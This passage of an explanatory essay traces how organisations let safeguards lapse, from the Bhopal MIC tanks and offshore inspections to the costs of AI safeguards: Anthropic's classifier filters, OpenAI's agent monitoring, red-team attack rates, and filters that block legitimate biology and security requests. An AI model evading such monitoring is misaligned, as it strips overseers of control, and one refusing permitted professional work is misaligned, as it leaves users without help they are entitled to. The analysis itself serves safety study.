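Leaving the refrigeration on would not have provided even this benefit, because tank 610 had no working circulation pump after 19 October. For this reason, Bloch (2019), in *MIC Storage System Hazard Analysis*, does not count the refrigeration as an independent safeguard. Keeping tank 610 cold through November would have taken refrigerant, electricity and a pump that did not leak.

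The alarm depended on the same pump, and Bloch points out that there was no separate high-pressure alarm to distinguish a stopped pump from a contaminated tank. The pump on tank 610 was out of action, so the alarm would probably have been sounding for weeks before the water got in.

If the tank had been cold and the alarm silent until that night, though, staff at Bhopal might have had the warning within an hour that Browning expected at Institute. They would still have had few ways to stop the reaction. They could not easily have moved the MIC to the spare tank, because the pump was isolated and its own tank would not hold the pressure needed to push the liquid out. They could not have cooled the tank with hoses, because it was covered by a mound and concrete. But they could have started the scrubber sooner and warned the city. Ayres and Rohatgi argue that a loudspeaker truck telling people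 to breathe through wet cloths would have saved hundreds or thousands of lives.

### Could the scrubber and the flare have coped?

Union Carbide's investigators estimated that MIC and reaction products left the tank at a combined average of 40,000 pounds an hour for two hours. The table converts this and the scrubber figures to tonnes.

| | Tonnes per hour |
|---|---|
| Release from tank 610, all material | 18 |
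| Release from tank 610, unreacted MIC only | 12 |
| Bhopal scrubber, maximum, from CounterPunch | 9.5 |
| Bhopal scrubber, full capacity, from Ayres and Rohatgi | about 8 |
| Bhopal scrubber, rated capacity at 35 °C, from Ayres and Rohatgi | 0.09 |
| Institute emergency scrubber, from CounterPunch | 27 |

Ayres and Rohatgi do not explain the large gap between their two figures. The lower figure is for gas at 35 °C and modest pressure, so it may describe normal operation, while the higher may be the most the scrubber could neutralise in an emergency.

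On the most generous comparison, the Bhopal scrubber could have neutralised about three quarters of the MIC. The real share would have been lower, because that comparison uses an average and the gas came faster in the worst minutes of the release. The gas was also very hot. The former employee puts its flow at four to five times the scrubber's design rate, too fast for it to mix properly with the caustic soda. Neutralising MIC also releases heat, and Ayres and Rohatgi expected much of it to escape through the scrubber's overflow. Loss Prevention Bulletin's 2024 account also concludes that a fully working scrubber would probably have been overloaded quickly.

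An overloaded scrubber can still neutralise some of the gas. Ayres and Rohatgi mention a claim that the scrubber, had it been running, could have neutralised up to seven tonnes even with its caustic soda depleted, or around a fifth to a quarter of what escaped. A colder tank would also have helped the scrubber, because a slower reaction releases gas at a lower rate. Judging each safeguard separately therefore understates what they could have done together.

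The evidence on the flare is thinner. Bloch and Vaughen describe it as the safeguard meant to destroy a large release if the scrubber could not handle it. Ayres and Rohatgi thought it was lucky that the flare was out of action, because lighting it in a leak of that size would have caused a violent explosion. They give no design rate to support this, and a 2024 article in Loss Prevention Bulletin says only that nobody will ever know whether the flare could have handled the release. An explosion next to the other MIC tanks might have been worse than the leak, so the flare can't simply be counted as a lost chance to stop the gas.

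### Design faults or disabled safeguards?

The dispute over blame is partly about these capacities. Union Carbide's position in the 1985 summary was that the accident grew so large because of the "incremental degradation of previously well designed safety measures". If so, the plant would have been safe with its safeguards running, and the people who ran it were at fault. The scrubber figures count against this. The former employee, who accepts the company's sabotage theory, gives design only a small role but also doubts that the safeguards could have handled so much water.

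The Indian government's scientists, Varadarajan and colleagues, blamed the design. They criticised the needless storage of large amounts of MIC in very large tanks for long periods, the choice of materials, the instruments, and the lack of any quick way to dispose of unstable material. A press release issued with their report called the sabotage theory "obviously an afterthought", according to a December 1985 news story reposted by Sikh Heritage Education. On this view, keeping the safeguards on would have reduced the harm, but storing less MIC would have limited it whatever else failed. The government had a stake in the findings because it was seeking compensation from Union Carbide, and government-controlled banks were among the Indian company's shareholders.

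Eckerman and Børsen hold the parent company and the governments of India and Madhya Pradesh responsible. Union Carbide had once made the same insecticide without MIC but switched to the more hazardous MIC process for economic reasons. It also chose the Bhopal plant's design and had seats on the Indian company's board. The state government had set aside a zone for dangerous industries but allowed the MIC plant to be built near the railway station instead. Even with working safeguards, thousands of people would still have lived beside a large stock of MIC with no emergency plan to protect them.

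Bloch traces the accident to design and purchasing. In an article with Vaughen in AIChE's magazine, he describes the cheap carbon steel in the vent pipes as a saving that made sense only while staff used the transfer pumps as designed. In this account, cost-cutting was still a cause, but it happened during construction, years before the refrigeration dispute. The account also implies that staff could not have followed an order to keep every safeguard running without first fixing the pumps.

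This fits the evidence better than Union Carbide's version does, though the company was right that a cold, half-empty tank with a working alarm would have been much safer. It is also not always easy to separate a design fault from a disabled safeguard. Ayres and Rohatgi suggest that the designers could have included an interlock to stop anyone from disconnecting the scrubber or the refrigeration while there was MIC in the tanks, though they admit that it would have made maintenance harder. The circulation pumps at Bhopal failed several times a year, so an interlock would also have forced managers to choose between buying better pumps and emptying the tanks.

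## Why do organisations let safeguards lapse, and how common is it?

Safeguards lapse mainly because working around a fault usually saves money or trouble at once without any visible harm. Bhopal's managers, for example, worked around leaking pumps when they could have paid for better ones. Organisations with hazardous equipment face this choice all the time, and lapses seem to be common. British inspectors who visited offshore oil and gas installations between 2004 and 2007 found fault with the physical condition of more than half of them. Very few lapses end in disaster, so it is hard to learn from disasters how dangerous a lapse is.

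### Pressure from cost and workload

The best-known account of how this happens is by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. His 1997 paper, *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictures everyday work as moving within three boundaries: bankruptcy, an unbearable workload, and loss of control over the hazard. Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do the job to avoid overwork. Both pressures move work towards loss of control over the hazard. People also constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, and the pressures cause these variations to add up to a drift in the same direction. Safety campaigns push against this drift only while somebody keeps them going.

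Extra layers of protection make it harder to see how close a plant is to an accident. If staff stop one safeguard, the others remain and nothing happens, so nobody learns that the danger has grown. The danger also depends on what other departments have done to their safeguards. Rasmussen concludes that where pressure to save money dominates, layered defences are likely to "degenerate systematically through time".

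Rasmussen cites Bhopal, Chernobyl and the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, and argues that none of them resulted from independent failures that happened to coincide. At Zeebrugge, the people responsible for the ship's cargo, passengers, timetable and crew were each trying to keep costs down, and none of them could see the combined effect.

Bhopal fits this account only partly. The cuts to maintenance do, but staff stopped using the transfer pumps to avoid breathing MIC.

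### How a departure comes to seem normal

Cost and workload do not explain why competent people fail to notice the danger. One explanation is that people come to accept a departure from a safety standard because nothing bad has followed. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. A rubber seal, or O-ring, had failed in a joint of one of the booster rockets. Hot gas was never supposed to damage these seals, but engineers had found erosion on them after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage, decided that the seal still had enough margin, and recorded the risk as acceptable. They then judged later damage against what they had already accepted.

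Safeguards can lapse without anyone breaking a rule. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that, in Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster, the people who authorised the launch sincerely believed it was safe. The night before, the booster manufacturer's engineers argued against launching in the cold, but by then the burden of proof had reversed and they had to show that the launch was unsafe.

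Barkett and colleagues also describe what Vaughan called structural secrecy, in which the ordinary division of labour keeps a warning from the people who could act on it, even though nobody is hiding it. Bhopal shows signs of both processes. The plant rewrote its manuals to describe working without refrigeration, which made the departure official. Union Carbide acted on its experts' warning about stored MIC at its American plant but not in India.

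In April 1994 two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather, killing 26 people. Scott Snook, a US Army officer who became an organisational researcher, attributed the accident to "practical drift", in which separate groups gradually move away from a shared procedure. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes his definition of the term as the "slow steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedure".

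The written procedures for the operation required the units to coordinate closely. In daily work they seldom depended on one another, so each adapted the rules to its own job without harm. When the fighters met the helicopters, everyone's safety depended on a procedure they no longer shared. The helicopter crews were not on the fighters' radio frequency, and each group assumed that the others were following the written procedures. The same may have happened among the staff who took Bhopal's safeguards out of service.

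### Managers who know the risk

The rival explanation is that managers understand the danger and accept it because they expect to save more than they lose. Researchers call this the amoral calculator model. Vaughan rejected it for Challenger, but it does describe some organisations. In *Accidents, Normal*, the American sociologist Charles Perrow describes a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by trading currencies with its premiums than by preventing claims. It cut the number of property inspectors and took on riskier buildings. More buildings burned or exploded, but the trading profits more than covered the claims, and the public bore the rest of the harm.

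After an accident, it is hard to tell this kind of calculation from drift, because both can begin with a saving. They differ in what managers knew and whether they weighed it. One can also follow the other in the same organisation, for example when a manager knowingly accepts a risk and a successor inherits the arrangement as the normal way to run the plant. The distinction matters because the threat of larger penalties can change a calculation but does much less about a danger that managers do not see.

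### Why Perrow called Bhopal avoidable

Perrow is best known for a more pessimistic theory, published in *Normal Accidents* in 1984, months before the Bhopal disaster. He argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however hard people try to prevent one. The parts of these systems interact in complex ways, so small failures can combine unexpectedly, and they are tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. He called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, although they may be very rare.

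Perrow's model case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. Four failures occurred together, one of them in a newly installed safety device. Staff could easily have handled any one failure alone, but the combination produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and staff made things worse by following their training.

Perrow did not count Bhopal as a normal accident, although he considered chemical plants prone to them. He wrote that designers, managers and workers had all made large mistakes there and that the accident was clearly avoidable. He said the same of Challenger and Chernobyl.

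If Bloch's reconstruction is right, however, the leaking pump seals led, step by step, to the jammed valve that let the water in. Hardly anyone would have predicted that sequence, and it resembles the interactions in Perrow's theory. But in a pure normal accident nobody has done anything seriously wrong, and staff at Bhopal knew that the refrigerant was gone and that the alarm was useless. Perrow therefore seems right that Bhopal was not a normal accident. If it had been one, better care of the safeguards would not have been enough, and such plants would have had to be redesigned or closed.

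Perrow gives three reasons why avoidable accidents still happen in dangerous systems. Production pressure makes small failures more likely. Investigators often have an interest in blaming the operators, which leaves the system unchanged. And organisations can pass the cost of accidents on to the public, as the reinsurer did.

### What a quiet year tells the operator

Rasmussen and Vaughan both rely on the idea that people take the absence of accidents as evidence of safety. That evidence is weak. Suppose something dangerous, such as water getting into a tank, happens on average once in ten years at a plant with four independent layers of protection, each of which fails one time in ten. All four fail together one time in 10,000, so the operator should expect a release once in 100,000 years. If three layers are off, the last one fails one time in ten, so the operator should expect a release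 once in 100 years.

If releases happen at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of getting through *t* years without one is e^(−*rt*).

| Layers working | Average time between releases | Chance of a quiet year | Chance of ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100,000 years | 99.999% | 99.99% |
| 3 | 10,000 years | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 1,000 years | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 100 years | 99.0% | 90.5% |
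| 0 | 10 years | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Turning off three of the four layers makes a release a thousand times more likely, but a year without one is still almost certain. Suppose a manager doesn't know whether all four layers are working or only one, and gives each possibility a 50% chance. After a year without a release, the manager should raise the chance that all four are working to 50.25%. It would take about 69 such years to raise it to two in three.

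In roughly nine years out of ten, nothing dangerous happens, so the safety layers have nothing to stop. Testing them is far more informative, because a layer that is off fails every test, so a single pass shows that it was on at the time.

Bhopal's own early years without a large release were no more reassuring. The National Research Council dates MIC production there from 1980. If the plant averaged one large release every ten years, as Bloch later estimated, it still had about a 60% chance of getting through its first five years without one.

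The example also raises a difficulty for the amoral calculator model. If a release would cost the operator $500 million, turning off three layers adds about $5 million a year in expected losses. A manager who calculated this would turn them off only to save more than that. But the saving shows up in the budget every year, while the loss doesn't show up until an accident happens. Managers who turn off safeguards to save small sums have probably misjudged the risk, or they expect somebody else to pay for it.

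Real plants are less safe than the table's figures imply because their layers share causes of failure. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from something that disables all four at once, such as the loss of a maintenance crew, all four fail together about one time in 100. A release then becomes likely about once in 1,000 years, even with nothing switched off. The same cause can also make the dangerous event more frequent. If losing the crew also lets water in every year, a release becomes likely about once in 100 years, which is as bad as having three of the four independent layers off.

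### Other safeguards that were off

In August 2008, a vessel exploded and killed two workers at Bhopal's sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, which Bayer had bought in 2002. Bresland and Vorderbrueggen (2009), the US Chemical Safety Board's chairman and lead investigator, traced the explosion to a heater that was too small.

The vessel broke down leftover methomyl, a toxic raw material for an insecticide, in hot solvent. An interlock, a device that automatically blocks an unsafe step, was supposed to keep methomyl out until the vessel contained clean solvent at a minimum temperature. The heater could not get the vessel that hot, so staff bypassed at least two interlocks at each start-up and let methomyl in early, because its breakdown gave off enough heat to warm the vessel the last few degrees.

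On the night of the explosion, staff had also not pre-filled the vessel with solvent, and they were using a new computer control system on which they had been inadequately trained. Methomyl concentrations above about 1% were likely to burst the vessel, and the concentration reached as much as 20%. The roughly 2.5-tonne vessel flew some 15 metres through the unit. A tank holding about 6 tonnes of MIC stood 24 metres from the explosion. The plant's MIC gas monitors were also out of service, although the Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* notes that Bayer's emergency staff presumed they were working.

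The company had known about the problem with the heater for years but had neither replaced it nor analysed the danger. Safety+Health's *CSB issues final report on Bayer blast* adds that Bayer restarted the unit too early under pressure to resume production. Managers' knowledge fits the amoral calculator model, but there is no sign that anyone weighed an explosion against the price of a heater, and without a safety analysis they could not have made that comparison properly. Bresland and Vorderbrueggen say that the workarounds "became the norm", which is closer to Vaughan's account. US rules had required management-of-change reviews since 1992, but the changes at Institute got inadequate reviews or none.

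Some safeguards lapse because they are a nuisance. The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people. Its chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, told a federal inquiry that the general alarm had been set to "inhibited" for about a year because managers did not want false alarms to wake people at night. In that mode the sensors still reported gas and fire to a control panel, but somebody had to sound the alarm by hand. The rig's owner, Transocean, denied that this was for convenience and said the setting was normal maritime practice, meant to stop minor local alarms from waking the whole rig. Both accounts may be accurate, but the warning that night depended on someone deciding to sound it during an emergency, as it had at Bhopal.

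A safeguard may also have been switched off on Northwest Airlines Flight 255, which crashed just after take-off from Detroit in August 1987, killing 156 people. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. A warning should have sounded when they advanced the throttles, but it had no electrical power. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, could not establish why. Some pilots of that type of aircraft used to pull the circuit breaker to silence the warning, which could go off needlessly during taxiing, but it is not known whether anyone did so on this flight.

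### How common are lapses?

The best base rates come from offshore oil and gas, because inspectors there examined installations that had not had a disaster. HSE ran an inspection programme called Key Programme 3 in British waters from 2004 to 2007. It covered nearly 100 installations and 33 companies, according to *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* by Powell (2008), who headed HSE's offshore division. Teams of three inspectors graded each topic green, amber for an isolated failure or incomplete system, or red for a major failing (HSE, *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*).

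The trade publication Offshore Technology reports that 58% of the installations were rated red or amber for the physical state of the plant. It also says that 16% "of these" were red, which could mean 16% of all the installations or 16% of the 58%, about 9% of the total. Chris Allen of the industry body Oil & Gas UK replied that the installations were not unsafe, because HSE would have had a duty to shut them down if they were.

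Tests of fire dampers on offshore installations measure safeguards more directly than the physical state of a plant does. The dampers sit in the ventilation ducts of the temporary refuges where staff shelter from a fire, and they have to close to keep smoke and gas out. Companies commonly claimed in their safety documents that the dampers would close about 99% of the time. HSE's *Testing regime for offshore TR-HVAC fire dampers & TR pressurisation requirements* (2006) reports that eight of the 17 systems tested had serious defects and another five had minor ones. Most of the failings were dampers that did not operate as designed.

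Eight serious defects in a sample of seventeen are very hard to reconcile with a reliability of 99%, although the sample is small and HSE does not explain how inspectors chose it. Some companies' tests could not have revealed the whole problem, because staff sent the closing signal from the control room. This checked the damper but not the gas detector that was supposed to trigger it. Long gaps between tests also gave the hinges time to corrode.

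Money was part of the reason. Powell writes that low oil prices in the 1990s led companies to cut staff and then maintenance, and Allen conceded that they "cut back too far". Steve Walker, an HSE manager, told Offshore Technology that companies had also expected the industry to end soon, and that when prices rose they no longer had enough competent people. Bhopal's managers also expected their plant to close.

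Offshore Engineer's *Tackling the backlog* reports that overdue maintenance on safety-critical equipment grew even while oil sold for about $100 a barrel. Between 2009 and 2014, overdue planned work rose from 500 to 2,200 hours per installation, and work that companies had formally deferred rose from 700 to nearly 4,000.

Powell's findings also suggest that cost pressure does not weaken every safeguard equally. Installations belonging to the same company often differed considerably. The ten mobile drilling rigs were in better overall condition than the fixed platforms, and Powell suggests this was partly because owners could resell them and customers audited them before hiring. But the rigs' safeguards were no better maintained, and their refuge ventilation and fire-water systems caused particular concern. This may be because buyers and customers notice a rusty deck more readily than a ventilation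 damper that will not close.

Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, publishes much lower failure rates. In 2025 the average ranged from 0.2% of tests for fire detectors to 2.5% for pressure relief valves. The emergency valves that isolate a platform from its pipelines failed 1.6% of tests, against an industry norm of 1%, and results varied greatly between facilities. Companies reported these figures from their own routine tests, so the figures would not count an alarm that staff had bypassed the week before. Neither the British nor the Norwegian figures include a rate for deliberate bypasses, the number most relevant to Bhopal.

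More recent British inspections have found widespread faults during a period without disasters. *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards* (Moore, 2025) summarises HSE's results for 2024. Inspectors rated 30% of the topics they assessed as poor or unacceptable and recorded 616 breaches across 102 installations. Nobody died offshore that year, and the industry body OEUK's *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025) reports a fifth consecutive year without a major release of oil or gas. The quiet-year calculation predicts this combination, although inspectors may also have focused on topics where they expected problems.

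One example is the Dunbar platform in the North Sea, where HSE wrote to the operator, TotalEnergies, in November 2022. The Press and Journal's *HSE documents lay bare alarming safety failings in North Sea* describes a fire-water system that failed its test because of debris in the nozzles. Staff put it back into service without checking the flow. For eight months they repeatedly confirmed the debris was there, but nobody assessed the risk or ordered a repair, and the company postponed the retest at least twice because it lacked equipment and people. There was no fire, so the public would probably never have heard of the failure without an inspection.

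Outside the oil industry, the evidence is mostly descriptive. Barkett and colleagues cite a 33-study review that found normalisation of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Drift is therefore not limited to chemical plants, but a collection of studies about drift cannot show what share of organisations drift.

### What disasters cannot show

Investigators study a plant after it explodes and blame the conditions they find there. Perrow objects that nobody then looks for plants that had the same conditions but no accident. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how often a missing safeguard leads to harm, or whether some other condition caused the accident.

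Hindsight makes this worse. Rasmussen points out that people in real jobs almost never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can stage a strike by doing so. Investigators will therefore nearly always find a broken rule after an accident, whether or not it mattered. Perrow gives the example of a 1985 gas release at Institute that sent about 100 people to hospital. Federal inspectors had declared the plant very safe shortly before the release, but when they returned afterwards they called it an accident waiting to happen.

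Looking only at failures can also hide a danger. When the presidential commission on the Challenger accident plotted only the earlier flights with damaged O-rings, it saw no clear connection between damage and temperature. The connection became clear when it added the undamaged flights. All four flights with seals at 63 °F (17 °C) or colder had damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66 °F (19 °C) or warmer.

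For chemical plants, the nearest thing to the missing comparison is a US government estimate, cited by Perrow, that American plants had 17 releases over 20 years with the potential to be as catastrophic as Bhopal. None killed people on that scale. Perrow argues that a catastrophe also requires a large quantity of toxic gas, wind in the wrong direction, and people living nearby who get no warning. Hundreds of plants had the potential for a disaster like Bhopal for decades, but only one has happened. It is therefore much safer to predict that an organisation will let its safeguards lapse than that the lapse will kill people.

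## What do AI safeguards cost the people who run them?

An operator has more reason to let an AI safeguard lapse when it is expensive or annoying. Computing cost is now a weak reason to drop filters on ordinary chat traffic, because Anthropic has made its filters far cheaper to run, but monitoring AI agents still takes a lot of computing power. The problems that customers and staff notice, such as blocked requests, are harder to fix, and better engineering can remove only some of them.

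### Computing power

A language model generates its answer in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. Each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model), so a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 billion operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters that also processes every token adds about 8 billion, or 15%. The operator runs this extra computation on every request, although almost all requests are harmless.

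Anthropic's first filters of this kind, published in 2025, added 23% to computing costs, which Cunningham and colleagues say made them less practical to deploy. The system they described in January 2026 costs much less to run because it first checks all traffic with a probe, a small calculation on numbers the model has already produced while writing its answer. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, roughly 20,000 times fewer than the 4-billion-parameter filter. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full filter, and the final decision on that traffic combines both scores.

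Much of the saving comes from using a first check that needs almost no compute. In an earlier two-stage design, a small filter checked everything and sent about 10% of traffic to a filter three times its size. If the larger filter uses 1 unit of compute per request, the small one uses 0.33 and the larger one adds 0.1 on average, for a total of 0.43. Replacing the small filter with a probe that passes on 5.5% of traffic reduces the total to about 0.055, an eightfold cut that matches the researchers' own figure.

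| Anthropic filter system | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 19 |
| Single filter reading question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 9 |
| Two-stage | 27.8 | 0.036% | 9 |
| Probe plus filter | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5 |

The paper's headline figure, a 40-fold cut in computation, compares the last system with the single filter, which used the most computation of the four. Compared with the previous generation, the cut is about 29-fold. If that generation added 23% to the computation needed, the new system adds less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the systems protected different models.

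The saving does not seem to have weakened the filter. People attacked the new system for an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. They found no single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One discovery is too few to rank this system above the two-stage one, because at the two-stage system's rate the attackers would have found one or two.

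Monitoring what AI agents do takes far more compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", where inference means running a model to produce output. The figure varies a lot between workloads and applies to OpenAI's own research, where the monitoring covers all tool use by a model called Astra, as well as training and tests in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools. This system also starts with checks on the model's internal activity at every token, which use little compute. The overhead probably comes from the later stages, in which automated investigators review the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole history of a session.

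If the 20% comes on top of the work being monitored, switching the monitoring off would let the same computers do about a fifth more research. A company short of computing power could well be tempted to do so, and no customer would notice. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI is not passing the cost on to customers and does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030. The total cost is unknown because OpenAI did not disclose how much of its computing it monitors.

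The new safeguards also delayed OpenAI's work. It stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it expanded the monitoring and secured its research systems. In mid-August it had yet to move a significant number of Astra workloads to the more secure systems. The delay may matter more than the computing the safeguards use to a company competing to release models first.

Developers may also have to spend more on the model itself for monitoring to work well. In separate research on models' written reasoning, OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power to match the larger one.

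### Blocked requests

Suppose a company handles ten million requests a day and its filter refuses 0.05% of them, the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured on live traffic in December 2025. The filter then blocks 5,000 requests a day. If 20 of the ten million are real attempts to get help with a weapon, and the filter catches them all, the other 4,980 blocked requests are legitimate.

Those 4,980 customers know something went wrong, and some complain. Nobody sees the harm prevented by the 20 correct blocks, and most of those 20 people would probably have failed to build a weapon anyway. A manager therefore gets daily evidence of the problems the filter causes and almost none of what it achieves, much as a plant manager learns little from a year without an accident. Better accuracy would help, but false refusals would have to fall about 250-fold before half the blocks were correct.

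Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its 2025 filters. Most of the apparent improvement probably did not come from the new design, because when they tested their own version of the previous generation, it refused only 0.073% of live traffic. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two-stage one. An operator can lower any filter's refusal rate by loosening its threshold, so the rate means little without a measure of what the filter misses.

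An average rate also doesn't show which users get blocked. At 0.05%, somebody who sends 20 ordinary requests a day would be blocked about once every 100 days. People who work in biology or computer security are blocked far more often, because their normal questions resemble the dangerous ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate filter did.

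Claude Fable 5 was an extreme case. When Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. That rate can't be compared directly with 0.05% of requests, since one session can contain many requests. The average also understated the effect on biologists, because the filter diverted almost every biology question to a weaker model.

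The filters also affected the model's scores in public tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that about 8% of the tasks in its main index went to the weaker model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Another tester, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. It published one set of scores that included the weaker model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. A strict filter therefore hurts a developer that sells its model partly on such scores, even when no customer complains.

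Yet the strict filter also had commercial value. Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. It chose instead to launch with a wide safety margin, blocking requests that were very likely harmless as well as those that were dangerous or ambiguous. The retraining it announced in August cut diversions by about 85% by narrowing this margin.

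Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Most of these blocks are not errors. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and a request for help with this may look the same whether it comes from a vaccine laboratory or from somebody planning an attack. A more accurate filter cannot separate identical requests, so the developer has to find out who is asking. By November, Anthropic was inviting biomedical and cybersecurity organisations to apply for the version with fewer safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This shifts the burden to the applicants, who have to prove who they are and what they do.

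Gains in filter accuracy may not last. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which was better at hacking than its predecessor, it chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity requests. Anthropic reported fewer false refusals than Fable 5 had at launch, but the filters were still more likely to trigger than those on the less capable Opus 5. Developers have a reason to be strict again each time they release a more dangerous model, so customers may face new false refusals just as the earlier ones are being fixed.

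### Lost capability

Users can run a model with downloadable weights without its filters, so its developer may instead make the model itself less capable of harm. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published a measure of what it gave up.

Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at hacking during training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in the later trial-and-error training. It removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model had chosen.

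*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on a test, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The cuts also put its model behind a rival open model from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

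The commercial cost looks small. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on a general test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Maier describes results with and without the removed data only for hacking, so the effect on other coding is unclear. People who defend computer systems also lose some of the model's help, because they use the same hacking skills to find flaws before attackers do. Moonshot itself argues that open models help teams check old code that rarely gets a security review.

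The downside was probably small because the cut was modest. A model that still solves 81% of such tasks remains a capable hacking tool. Bringing it back down to K3's level might also have required removing a lot of ordinary programming material, since finding a flaw involves much of the same work whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it.

Removing hacking material from the training data is a form of inherent safety, as storing less MIC at Bhopal would have been. It costs nothing to run, and nobody can quietly switch it off to save money. Someone with the weights could still train the model on that material, but that takes more effort than deleting a filter.

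### Costs that remain when safeguards improve

Cheaper and more accurate filters give operators less reason to disable them, but some reason remains. The Bhopal plant went without refrigeration even though it probably cost little to run, and a filter that adds 1% to computing costs can still lose a sale if it wrongly blocks a customer. Some safeguards also burden operators in ways that have little to do with computing or accuracy.

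Safeguards can also reduce customers' privacy. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began requiring that all traffic to these models, and to later ones of similar capability, be kept for 30 days. VKTR, a news site, reports that the rule covers business customers and people who reach the models through other companies' platforms. Anthropic says it will not train models on the data. It wants the records to detect attacks spread over several requests and to reduce false refusals.

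Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses, points out in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that governments may now be able to gain access to safety monitoring records. Engineers can encrypt the records and limit who may read them, but a court could still demand any log that reviewers can search, and a thief could still steal it. Deleting logs sooner would reduce that risk, but it would also hide any attack that lasted longer than the new retention period.

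Safeguards also take up people's attention, and engineering does little to reduce this either. When OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the work. Each false alarm takes several specialists' time, and one that they cannot resolve quickly also stops a research run.

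Waiting for approval becomes more irritating as models get faster. Suppose an agent needs an hour of computing to finish a job and must stop six times for a person to approve a step, with an average wait of five minutes. The job takes 90 minutes, and a third of that is waiting. If a new model works ten times as fast, the job takes 36 minutes, and the same 30 minutes of waiting now make up five sixths of the total. Anyone in a hurry will look for time to save there first. The operator can shorten the wait by letting software approve routine steps, but then no person checks those steps.

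## Have companies and users turned AI safeguards down on purpose?

Companies and users have often turned AI safeguards down on purpose, more often because the safeguards interfered with work than to save money directly. Most had a sensible reason, but they differed in whether they checked which protections would be left. Uber did not check properly before a fatal crash in 2018, and many people who use coding agents do not check now. Anthropic tested a replacement before it stopped asking users to approve every step.

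### Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how Uber had already given up several protections.

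Volvo had built the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. They worked when a person was driving and switched off whenever Uber's system took over. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

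Uber's engineers worried that the company's own system would brake violently for hazards that did not exist, so they built in a delay. If avoiding a collision needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 70% of gravitational acceleration), or a very abrupt start to the braking, the system took no action for one second while it checked the hazard again. The safety driver, the employee at the wheel, got no warning during that second. The system then braked if it could still avoid the collision within its limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, because the engineers had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. In 2018 Uber told investigators that it had kept emergency braking off under computer control to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior", as KQED reported.

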